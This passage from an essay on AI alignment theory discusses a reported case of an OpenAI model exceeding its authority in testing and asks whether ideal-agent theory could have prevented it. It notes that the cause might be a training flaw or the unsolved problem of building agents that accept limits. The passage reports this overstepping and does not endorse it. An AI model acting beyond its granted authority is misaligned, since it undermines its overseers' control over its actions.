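But testing revealed the problem, and OpenAI could try again. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #195* that the company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. None of this shows that OpenAI solved the problem or that a theory of ideal agents would have prevented it. The cause might have been an ordinary flaw in training that better experiments could fix. It might also have been that nobody knows how to build an agent that reliably accepts limits, which is close to a challenge Soares and Fallenstein described in 2014.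 Either could explain why a model exceeded its authority in tests.

The evidence for the theory would be more decisive if researchers derived a remedy from it that worked in a large trained system, preferably against a failure they had predicted before anyone saw it. There may not be much time to look for such a remedy. Zvi writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continue, but that they also might not.
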